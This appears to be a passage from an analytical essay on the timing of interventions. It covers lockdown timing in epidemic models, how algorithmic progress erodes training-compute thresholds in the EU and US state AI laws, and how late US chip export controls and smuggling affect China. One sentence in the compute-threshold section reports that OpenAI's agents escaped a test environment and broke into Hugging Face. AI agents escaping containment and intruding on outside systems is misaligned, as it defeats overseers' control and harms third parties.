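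An epidemic also rarely peaks everywhere in a country at once. Di Lauro and colleagues simulated nine loosely connected communities in which the disease arrived at different times. In one simulation, total infections fell from 75% to 63% of the population when each community started its own measure after about 40% of its people had caught the disease. Starting the measures everywhere at the same time reduced infections much less, because the epidemic was already over in some communities and had barely begun in others. If the aim was only to postpone infections, most of the benefit came from a quick response in the community where the disease first appeared.

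### A week early and a week late

These best dates are of limited use if missing them slightly does a lot of harm. In *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control* (2020), Morris, Rossine and colleagues worked out which measure of limited length would lower the peak most, then tested what happens if it starts at the wrong time. They assumed an R₀ of 3 and an average infectious period of 14 days.

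The best strategy first holds the number of infectious people level, so that the susceptible share declines without a surge, and then stops all transmission. No government could control people's contacts that precisely, but a fixed set of restrictions works almost as well. With perfect timing, 28 days of either approach cuts the peak from about 30% of the population to under 15%. After a well-timed measure, a second wave rises as high as the first. Morris and colleagues note that if there is no second wave, policymakers acted too late, because an earlier measure of the same length would have lowered the peak further.

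An error of one week does great damage. Morris and colleagues found that a measure starting a week late barely reduces the peak compared with doing nothing, especially if it stops all transmission. Solving their equations for a complete 28-day stop gives these approximate peaks:

| Start of the measure | People infectious when it starts | Highest share infectious at once |
|---|---|---|
| A week early | 8% | 23% |
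| Best date | 16% | 16% |
| A week late | 26% | 26% |
| Never | | 30% |

On these figures, starting a week before the best date achieves about half of the possible reduction in the peak, and starting a week after it achieves about a third. The best date falls while infections are rising quickly, so the share of people who are infectious changes a lot within a week.

The damage from a late start also happens before the measure begins. After an early start, the higher peak comes later, which gives the government time to expand hospitals, find treatments or impose new restrictions. The second wave also grows more slowly than the first would have, because fewer people are susceptible. For these reasons Morris and colleagues advise governments to act early, even though their optimum involves waiting.

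As insurance, they also tested a weak but lasting measure that reduces transmission by 25% throughout the epidemic, lowering R₀ from 3 to 2.25. According to the model's formula for the peak, this measure alone brings the highest infectious share down to about 20%, which is better than a complete 28-day stop that starts a week early or late. It adds little to a perfectly timed short measure, but it greatly reduces the harm from starting one late. Infections at first double about every eight days instead of every five, so a week's error matters less.

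Morris and colleagues assume that everyone mixes evenly and that policymakers know the state of the epidemic exactly. They kept the model simple to show that mistiming is dangerous even without the complications of a real epidemic. Poor data make mistiming worse. In the earlier example with England's growth rate, a government relying on reported cases would have acted 13 days late.

### Seven more days of lockdown, more infections

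Britton and Leskelä found a case in which an extra week of lockdown causes more people to catch the disease. They simulated a country of 10 million people, 1,000 of them infectious at the start. A 20-day lockdown that cuts transmission by 75% works best if it runs from day 23.6 to day 43.6, and 75.8% of people then catch the disease. If the lockdown starts seven days earlier and still ends on day 43.6, 90.7% catch it, an increase of about 1.5 million people, or 19.7%.

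Working backwards from these totals with the vulnerability equation shows why. About 38% of the population recovers during the 20-day lockdown, but only about 15% during the 27-day one, because the longer lockdown starts before infections have grown much. When it ends, about 80% of people are still susceptible and about 1% are infectious, so a large second wave follows.

This result depends on the fixed end date. A 27-day lockdown starting on day 23.4 would have reduced the total to 72.3%, so the extra week helps if it comes at the end. Britton and Leskelä proved that, in their model, adding restrictions after a measure has ended never increases total infections. Adding restrictions beforehand can increase them, because fewer people are then infectious during the main measure.

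Britton and Leskelä found that starting too early is about as bad for total infections as starting too late. Morris and colleagues found that starting too late is worse for the peak. A government that cares mainly about hospital capacity therefore has more reason to err on the early side than one that cares only about total infections.

### When earlier is better

Even the best short lockdown has a bad outcome. In Britton and Leskelä's hypothetical country of 10 million people, it leaves about 7.6 million infected. Between 38,000 and 76,000 of them would die at a fatality rate of 0.5 to 1%, the range Di Lauro and colleagues give for COVID-19. England, with more than five times as many people, had about 48,600 deaths in its first wave, although its epidemic was far from over. Waiting for the ideal moment makes sense only if the government cannot keep infections down for longer.

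An early start is better if the government can sustain the measure. Kiss stressed this in Ousby (2021), *Coronavirus modelling*, where the University of Sussex publicised the research. He said the argument for waiting applied only to measures that could not last, and that governments should introduce sustainable ones early and keep them until the outbreak was under control. Di Lauro and colleagues propose a test for whether a measure is sustainable, which is to ask policymakers if they would keep it when infections were at or above today's level and lifting it would increase them further. If they would lift it anyway, and they want to lower the peak or total number of infections, they should save it for later.

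How long people will tolerate a restriction depends on the disease as well as the measure. Restrictions that people would have tolerated only briefly for the 2009 influenza might be sustainable for COVID-19, which killed a larger share of those infected. A government can therefore misjudge whether a restriction is sustainable, particularly at the start, when estimates of the fatality rate are uncertain.

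A country may also need strict measures for only a limited time if it can eliminate the disease. The models here cannot represent this, because their infectious share never reaches zero. Real chains of infection can die out, which is more likely when few remain. New Zealand, Taiwan and Vietnam aimed to eliminate COVID-19. A country that eliminates the disease still has to stop it from returning, because most of its people remain susceptible.

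If a lockdown or a pause in AI development must end, the benefit of starting it early depends on what changes before it ends. In an epidemic, one such change is the arrival of a vaccine, which can make people immune without their catching the disease. On 16 March 2020 the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team (2020) warned that transmission would quickly rebound if Britain relaxed strict measures, so the country would have to maintain them until a vaccine was available, potentially for 18 months or more.

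An early lockdown may work without a vaccine if another measure can take over from it. Contact tracing, for example, takes time to set up and works best when there are few infections. The lockdown can provide that time and keep infections low enough for tracing to work.

The best policy can reverse depending on how soon help will arrive. *Lockdown interventions in SIR models* (2021) weighs the economic cost of restrictions against the harm from infection over periods of different lengths. Over a short period, the best policy is a severe lockdown that prevents the disease from spreading, but over a long one it is to let the population reach herd immunity while limiting the economic loss. By late 2020 the wait for a vaccine was nearly over. Rawson, Huntingford and Bonsall (2020) argued in *Temporary “Circuit Breaker” Lockdowns Could Effectively Delay a COVID-19 Second Wave* that short lockdowns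 could delay the peak of Britain's second wave until early spring. By then, people who would have caught the virus in the winter could have been vaccinated.

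## Compute thresholds in law: how better algorithms erode them

A law tied to a training compute threshold weakens while it is in force. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and researchers keep finding methods that reach the same capability with fewer operations. Developers can therefore stay below the threshold while building models with capabilities that once required compute above it.

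### Why laws count operations

Legislators want to control dangerous capabilities, but nobody can test a model for them before it exists, whereas a developer can calculate training compute in advance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains why compute is a reasonable substitute. Models have become more capable largely through bigger training runs, and many of the resulting capabilities, such as automated hacking, can do harm as well as good. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, adds that the results of a bigger run were roughly predictable, so regulators could prepare for them. A high threshold also exempts universities and small companies, which cannot afford such runs.

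Even in 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds* argued for using a compute threshold only as a first filter. It recommended that regulators update the threshold as the technology changes and use other measures alongside it.

### The thresholds in force

The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used 10^26. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but three US states have since written the same number into law.

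| Law | Threshold | Start date | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | August 2025 | Evaluate and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks; publish transparency reports; send the state risk assessments and incident reports |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | 1 January 2027 | Largely the same as California |
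| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10^26 | 1 January 2027 | Largely the same, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) is the source for the state dates and duties. A first violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million in any of the three states, and a repeat violation up to $3 million in New York and Illinois. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists all three laws as enacted as of October 2026. There is no numerical threshold at the federal level. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a Trump administration executive order set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models and left the director of the National Security Agency to define which models qualify.

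The four laws use training compute to decide which models and companies have duties, but none of them caps it. The European law, the AI Act, is more flexible than the state laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but the European Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities. Under the state laws, a model is not a frontier model, however capable it is, if its training took 10^26 operations or fewer.

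The states also consider company size, placing the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Skadden also reports that New York requires more than $100 million in compute costs, though the law firm Latham & Watkins calls the three states' definitions materially identical. If the cost test applies, cheaper chips as well as better algorithms will weaken New York's law, because a run of 10^26 operations will eventually cost less than $100 million.

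### How fast a fixed number erodes

Suppose methods improve by a factor g each year, so that reaching a given capability takes 1/g as much compute as it did a year earlier. A capability that needs 10^26 operations now will need, after t years,

C(t) = 10^26/g^t

| g | Operations after one year | Operations after two years | Chips needed after two years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
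| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 25 months |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 890 | 15 months |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 9 | 7 months |

The chip counts assume a three-month training run on Nvidia H100s, each doing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The original run of 10^26 operations would take about 32,000 chips.

Chip counts matter much more to an international cap than to a disclosure law, because inspectors would have to enforce a cap by watching large clusters of chips, while a disclosure law relies on companies to report their own figures. Barnett points out that as methods improve, developers could train dangerous models in runs that the cap permits, and later on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. He writes that compute limits would probably become unworkable if one consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model. For a capability that takes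 10^26 operations today, a single H100 would be enough after a little over nine years if g, the yearly multiplier on algorithmic efficiency, is 3, after just under six years if it is 6, and after two and a half years if it is 60.

### Why estimates run from 3 to 60

Barnett takes his range of 3 to 60 from earlier research. The low end comes from a 2024 analysis led by Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI. It found that the compute needed for language models to reach a given accuracy at predicting text had halved about every eight months, a little under a threefold reduction a year. That measure doesn't capture improvements in the later stages of training, where models learn to solve problems and follow instructions.

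The middle figure, about sixfold, comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a statistical model to place many benchmarks on one scale, which allows comparisons between AI models that never took the same tests. It then estimates how much less compute newer models needed to reach the same score. This estimate covers more kinds of progress than one based on text prediction, but it depends on benchmarks being a fair guide to capability.

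The high end comes from Aaron Scher, a colleague of Barnett's, who in 2025 estimated how quickly developers catch up with a capability that somebody has already reached. Later developers have an advantage because they know the goal is achievable and can train a small model on the output of a larger one. The state definitions count the compute used for a model's original training and any later modifications, but they seem to leave out the compute used to train a larger model it learned from.

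Part of the disagreement is about how to divide progress between algorithms and compute, and g is very sensitive to that division. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress to algorithms. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity of the largest data centre has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. If compute grows at that rate and accounts for the rest of the progress, a 60% share for algorithms implies a g of about 6, and an 80% share implies a g of more than 100.

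A g of 60 probably describes quick catching up over short periods, since it is hard to believe over longer ones. New York's and Illinois's laws will take effect a little over three years after Biden's order first used 10^26. In that time, methods would improve 33-fold at a g of 3, about 290-fold at a g of 6, and more than 400,000-fold at a g of 60. At the last rate, a model with a billion parameters, trained on about 40 billion fragments of text, would match what 10^26 operations could achieve in 2023. The right value for a law depends on its target. One of the lower figures is more relevant to a law meant to catch the first model with some new ability. A cap also has to stop everyone who follows, and they may improve much faster.

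Progress may have sped up this year. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. The models' log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. This speed-up can't be converted directly into a value of g, because larger training runs also reduce prediction errors. The data come from one company, and only some of the 13 models fall in the fast period. But a staff member at METR, the evaluation organisation that published the analysis, thought more efficient use of compute was a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

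In January 2025 Caputo criticized compute thresholds, warning that compute would become a less reliable measure of capability. He saw growing evidence that companies were running out of text for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. He expected them to turn to methods such as longer reasoning, which add capability without a bigger pretraining run. His warning proved correct, but better pretraining is a large part of the reason. According to OpenAI's figures, pretraining has since improved faster than before.

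### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that some of these models had advanced the frontier. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figures include reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

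Those models are therefore not frontier models under the three state laws. If Anthropic has trained even one model above the threshold, it is still a frontier developer, with duties that apply to the whole company. But the duties attached to each new frontier model, such as publishing a transparency report, would not cover its smaller models. A company that kept every model below 10^26 would have no duties under these laws, regardless of its revenue or its models' capabilities. The disclosure matters less in Europe, where the threshold is ten times lower and the Commission can designate models below it.

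LessWrong commenters focused mostly on international agreements. One, backslashN, called the news really bad for proposals that depend on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public, assuming that every cluster large enough to exploit them would be monitored. If frontier models need less compute than the plan assumed, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that secret projects would be easier to run than Plan A assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

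Vladimir Nesov, in a reply to backslashN, thought this went too far. Kaplan's statement covers most of the models Anthropic released, so the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov argued that the compute required for the more dangerous capabilities is what matters for a cap. He guessed that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods have since cut the compute needed by a factor of about three. If so, matching Fable 5.0 today would take about 10^26 operations, and matching the newer Fable 5.2 would take more.

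Nesov answers the claim that a cap at 10^26 is already useless, but the figures in the reply suggest that the cap will weaken. By those figures, a developer obeying the cap could now train a model equal to Fable 5.0, and after another year of sixfold progress, the same model would need less than 2 × 10^25 operations. Nesov's figures are guesses, and Kaplan did not say which models exceeded 10^26, so outsiders cannot tell how far the strongest models are above the threshold.

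### Bigger budgets push the other way

Companies have also been buying far more compute, which pushes their models over a fixed threshold. If training runs grew 3.3-fold a year, the same rate as the largest data centre, a company that used 3 × 10^25 operations for its best model this year would use about 10^26 next year.

Forecasters have worried that thresholds would catch too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 today, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to cope with many qualifying models or keep raising the threshold.

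These counts could be too high or too low. Companies rarely publish their training compute, so forecasters rely on outside estimates, and Kaplan says those for Anthropic have typically been too high. Epoch AI identifies a source of undercounting in its own data, where smaller models become less likely to appear as a threshold falls behind the frontier.

Even if the forecasts are right, larger budgets do not stop better methods from weakening a threshold, because models below it can become more capable even as the number above it grows. This may be tolerable for a disclosure law, provided that new dangers appear first in the largest runs. Some of Anthropic's smaller models advanced the frontier, which weakens that assumption. Larger budgets do not help a cap, because they give companies more reason to break it and do not reduce what companies can achieve while obeying it.

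A better argument for compute caps is that some algorithmic improvements save compute mainly in very large training runs. A developer limited to small runs would benefit less from them, so capability below a cap would grow more slowly than estimates of algorithmic progress from frontier models imply.

### Lowering, indexing or replacing the number

The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold. A tenfold cut offsets 25 months of progress if g is 3, 15 months if it is 6 and seven months if it is 60. But someone needs the power to make the cut. The AI Act requires the Commission to keep its criteria up to date. California's bill would have let the state's attorney general adjust the definitions by regulation, but legislators removed that power to satisfy opponents, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. They also dropped independent audits and excluded models below the compute threshold.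 Under the act as passed, the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions each year from 2027, and legislators must pass a new law to adopt them.

Indexing would avoid repeated votes, but its proponents can want the threshold to move in opposite directions. Kumar and Manning examined a threshold that would cover any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and forecast that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. Such a threshold rises as training budgets grow, which keeps the regulator's workload manageable and the focus on the leading companies, but it exempts older frontier models that are no safer than before. To keep covering the same capability, a threshold has to fall by a factor of g each year, and so covers more and more developers.

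Capability tests address the danger directly, but a regulator has to know which models to test and have the staff to test them. Caputo expected the 10^25 threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because the EU's AI Office cannot evaluate every general-purpose model. Tests also can only be run once a model is at least partly trained, whereas a compute threshold can apply before training begins.

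A revenue threshold is easier to check than a compute threshold, and better algorithms do not erode it. A law that applied to every AI developer with more than $500 million in revenue would cover all of Anthropic's models, large and small. It would miss a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply, which becomes more likely as algorithms improve. For disclosure, though, revenue alone already looks like a better trigger than revenue combined with 10^26 operations. California may go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces a state review that recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout development, and a power to order emergency shutdowns. These recommendations are not yet law.

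Changing the trigger would not close every gap. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident. OpenAI is among the largest AI companies, so a wider test of company size would not by itself have required it to report the break-in.

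### A late law or a fixed number

To separate the harm done by delay from the harm done by a fixed number, suppose that a dangerous capability needs C₀ operations today and that a law covers every model above a lower threshold, L. The law stops catching that capability after

T = ln(C₀/L)/ln g

years. If C₀ is 10^27, L is 10^26 and g is 6, T is about 15 months. The date on which the law takes effect appears nowhere in the formula. A law that starts today covers the capability for 15 months, and one that starts six months late covers it for nine. Each month of delay costs one month of coverage, a steady loss, even though the compute requirement shrinks exponentially. After 15 months both laws fail, and the early one fails just as completely.

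The fixed threshold has therefore weakened the American state laws more than their timing has. If New York's law had taken effect in 2024, it would still exempt a model trained in 2026 with 9 × 10^25 operations. An earlier start would have produced two more years of useful reports, but the threshold would be no better today.

*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes a dilemma for policymakers, who can entrench ineffective rules by acting too soon or leave serious risks unaddressed by waiting. It presents SB 53 as a way to ease this dilemma because the law generates evidence for later policies. That is a good reason to start disclosure early, and the part of the law most likely to become entrenched, the compute threshold, is easy to identify in advance. A legislature could write a yearly reduction in the threshold into the original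 law. Even a poor guess at g, the yearly rate of algorithmic improvement, would help. If methods improved sixfold a year and the threshold fell to a third of its previous level each year, the capability permitted below it would grow as if compute had doubled each year, rather than increased sixfold.

Delay does much more harm to a cap on training. To hold back the same capability, a cap that comes a year late has to be lower by a factor of g. If g is 6, inspectors have to find and watch clusters a sixth of the size after one year's delay and one thirty-sixth of the size after two. Enforcement therefore gets harder at a compounding rate, although nobody has measured how quickly the number of relevant clusters grows as their size falls. Starting early does not solve the problem permanently, because methods keep improving after the cap takes effect. Barnett therefore expects that holding back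 AI for more than a few months would require restrictions on some AI research as well as on chips and training runs.

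## Chip export controls: what happens to chips already sold

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. These controls stop future sales but do not recall chips already sold, so the later a control comes, the more chips buyers keep. Those chips make up a smaller share of the world's total each year, but they can train better models as training methods improve.

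### Four years of tightening and loosening

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, sets the controls. Its earliest measures covered chipmaking equipment and individual companies, such as the Chinese electronics maker Huawei in 2019. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a trend towards tighter controls since 2022, with many interruptions.

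| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips, with more on chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Lower performance limits, covering more chips | Tighter |
| December 2024 | More equipment covered; many more Chinese companies blacklisted | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide licensing, never enforced | Tighter on paper |
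| April 2025 | Licence required for Nvidia's H20 chip | Tighter |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | H20 restriction lifted | Looser |
| November 2025 | One-year suspension of a rule covering affiliates of blacklisted companies | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for renting computing power to Chinese companies, and for exports to five more countries | Tighter |

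Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed the H20 to stay within the 2023 export limits. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025. After the US lifted its restriction on the H20 in July, China restricted imports of the chip.

In January 2026 the US made it easier to sell China a stronger chip, the H200. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications to sell China H200s and weaker chips case by case, when they would previously have refused almost all of them. Exporters may ship China at most half as many of a given chip as they have shipped to American customers, and an independent US laboratory must test each shipment. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), an analysis by the think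 tank IFP, estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips.

Chinese companies could also rent computing power from data centres abroad. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS had treated such services as outside its rules since a 2009 opinion. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, narrows this gap. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide Chinese companies with more than the equivalent of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Sales to American companies operating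 in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports them.

As of December 2026, Chinese companies cannot normally buy the most powerful American chips in any country. Exporters can apply to sell H200s to Chinese companies in China, and renting chips on a large scale requires a licence. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group considers whether the US will bargain with China over the controls or enforce them firmly, and expects something in between.

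### How a late control fades

A buyer's chips are a stock, and its purchases are a flow that adds to the stock. A control that works perfectly cuts the flow to zero and leaves the stock as it was, apart from chips that wear out. Meanwhile the rest of the world keeps buying. If the world's stock grows by a factor G each year, a buyer that held a share s when the control began holds, after t years,

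s/G^t

If the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every year and a buyer's stock stays the same, the buyer's share falls to one eighth of its original level in three years, for example from 10% to 1.25%.

Growth is currently faster than that. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and that the capacity of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gave an earlier estimate of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That period includes 2023, when quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold, according to Epoch AI. At 2.6-fold a year, the buyer's share falls to about one eighteenth in three years.

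The effect of delay can be worked out in the same way. Suppose a country has always bought 10% of the world's AI chips, and compare a complete ban at the end of 2025 with one a year later:

| End of year | World stock (2025 = 100) | Buyer's share, ban at end of 2025 | Buyer's share, ban at end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 2026 | 260 | 3.8% | 10% |
| 2027 | 676 | 1.5% | 3.8% |
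| 2028 | 1,758 | 0.6% | 1.5% |

Delaying the ban by a year leaves the buyer with 26 units of computing power instead of 10, or 2.6 times as much, just as delay multiplies infections in an epidemic. But the difference between the buyer's shares under the two bans shrinks from about six percentage points at the end of 2026 to less than one at the end of 2028.

The H20 sales are a real example of this. Epoch AI estimates that the chips sold have as much computing power as about 220,000 Nvidia H100s, which was about 1% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. If that stock grew 2.6-fold over the next year, their share would fall to about 0.4%.

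Late controls on chipmaking equipment leave a different problem, because machines already sold keep making chips. The buyer's stock of chips keeps growing, but a fixed number of machines adds roughly the same number each year, while the rest of the world's purchases multiply.

### Why the same chips become more dangerous

If training methods become six times as efficient each year, a model that takes 32,000 H100s to train today will take about 890 two years from now. A buyer with 32,000 chips could then train 36 such models at once, or one much better model. By then, the buyer's share of the world's computing power would have fallen to about a seventh of what it is today.

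Whether a late control recovers its value therefore depends on its aim. The chips China bought before a control matter less each year if the aim is for the US to have much more computing power than China, but more each year if the aim is to stop anyone from training a model that could, for example, help make a biological weapon. Even a country with 0.6% of the world's chips may have enough to train such a model.

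These two aims may be more compatible than they seem, because a country with more chips can also run more AI systems for defence. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought argues that the US could field several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker. His argument is more convincing for cyberattacks, where defenders can use AI to find and repair weaknesses, than for attacks that are hard to stop once they begin.

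### Smuggling

In practice, smugglers also get some chips past the controls. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of chips being diverted to China. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (*The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026)).

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

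The estimate combines two approaches. The first starts from court cases and news reports, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents left legitimate supply chains. Most of these allegations remain unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China, but most smuggling probably goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter is detected, with a range from 10% to 80%, and arrives at a median of 530,000. The second approach multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers, which gives 700,000. The two approaches are not entirely independent, because some of the same chips appear in both. The assumed detection rate is based on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

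Other estimates are similar. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025 and reached a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. In *No Red Flags* (2026), Nanos, Patel and Sherman report that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and networking, that is roughly a million H100s. Newer chips would provide more computing power for the same electricity.

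China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) treats this gap as consistent with smuggling, though the gap does not show what the goods were. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found three routes by which restricted chips probably reach Chinese users, including direct purchases by universities and research institutes.

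Smuggling does more lasting damage than starting controls late, because smuggling can grow with the market. According to Epoch AI's figures, it tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, growing slightly faster than new computing capacity worldwide. As long as that continues, smuggled chips will not shrink as a share of the world's computing capacity. The H20 restriction caused some of the increase by giving buyers more reason to smuggle, and the authorities have since broken up several large operations.

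Licensed sales could matter even more. An H200 performs about as many operations as an H100, so a million H200s would exceed Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025 by half. It is uncertain how many China will buy, especially after it restricted H20s. But a government concerned about chips sold before a control began should be at least as concerned about the chips it licenses afterwards.

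### Nine times the computing power

Parrack puts the US advantage over China in AI computing power at about nine to one. Customs data suggest a similar advantage. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the US and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven to one. China's share includes chips made in China. The US share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

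The gap between individual companies is smaller. Parrack estimates that a leading American AI company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The speedup is smaller than the difference in computing power because researchers cannot usefully run everything in parallel. Whether this lead would allow the US to slow down is a question for the discussion of pauses.

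The ratio cannot show how much the controls achieved, because American companies might have bought far more chips than Chinese companies anyway. The quality of China's chips is better evidence. China holds about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of their total computing power. 何 reports that Epoch AI attributes the gap to China's reliance on weaker chip models and the need to comply with export controls. If China's chips had been as powerful as the world average, the same number would have given it nearly twice as much computing power. Without controls, it might also have bought more chips.

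### Why chips are hard to replace

The strongest reason to expect controls on new chips to keep working is that very few factories can make these chips. Barnett notes that a handful of factories produce almost all high-end AI chips, and that a few suppliers dominate the markets for the high-bandwidth memory and lithography machines needed to make them. Almost all advanced AI chips also go through Taiwan for packaging, which joins the processor to its memory. New manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature, so Barnett doubts that anyone will soon find a way to make AI chips without such factories.

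China's own chip production is still small. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026. Without foreign memory, the figure could fall to around 1% by 2028, because Nvidia's output is growing quickly. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Processor factories are less of an obstacle than memory. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that SMIC, China's main contract chipmaker, would expand its advanced production from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It expected SMIC's capacity to stop limiting Huawei's output. Whether Chinese chip production grows sharply may therefore depend on whether export controls keep restricting China's access to memory and the machines used to make it.

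### The cost of giving China a reason to build

Critics argue that the controls give China a strong reason to replace American suppliers. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (mid-2025) points to Huawei's effort to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China, and to the models the Chinese company DeepSeek released despite the controls. It adds that the controls have cost chip companies outside China hundreds of billions of dollars, provoked Chinese restrictions on rare earths, and blocked cooperation on AI safety.

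DeepSeek's models show that good methods can make up for some missing computing power, so limiting chips does not stop progress, but they don't show that computing power no longer matters. The Cairo Review reports Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's comment that DeepSeek might come closer to American companies with unlimited computing power. Anthropic favours strict controls, but Clark's point applies to any company that wants to train larger models or serve more users.

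The argument about self-sufficiency is partly about timing. Suppose controls work only until China can make comparable chips, and also lead China to make them sooner. Then if the US imposes controls early, some of the period in which they work passes while models are still relatively weak. On this view, the US should have kept selling chips so that China stayed dependent on them, and cut off supplies only when the danger was greatest.

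If the US had waited to impose controls, China would have entered the later, more dangerous period with a larger stock of good chips, and it could have used the extra years of trade to buy more chipmaking equipment. It is also unclear whether continued sales would have kept China dependent on US chips. When the US allowed H20 sales again in 2025, China restricted them. That suggests either that China's drive for self-sufficiency did not depend on the controls or that the controls had already set off a lasting change. If the controls did set off a lasting change, the critics are right about the cause, but loosening the controls now would not reverse that change.

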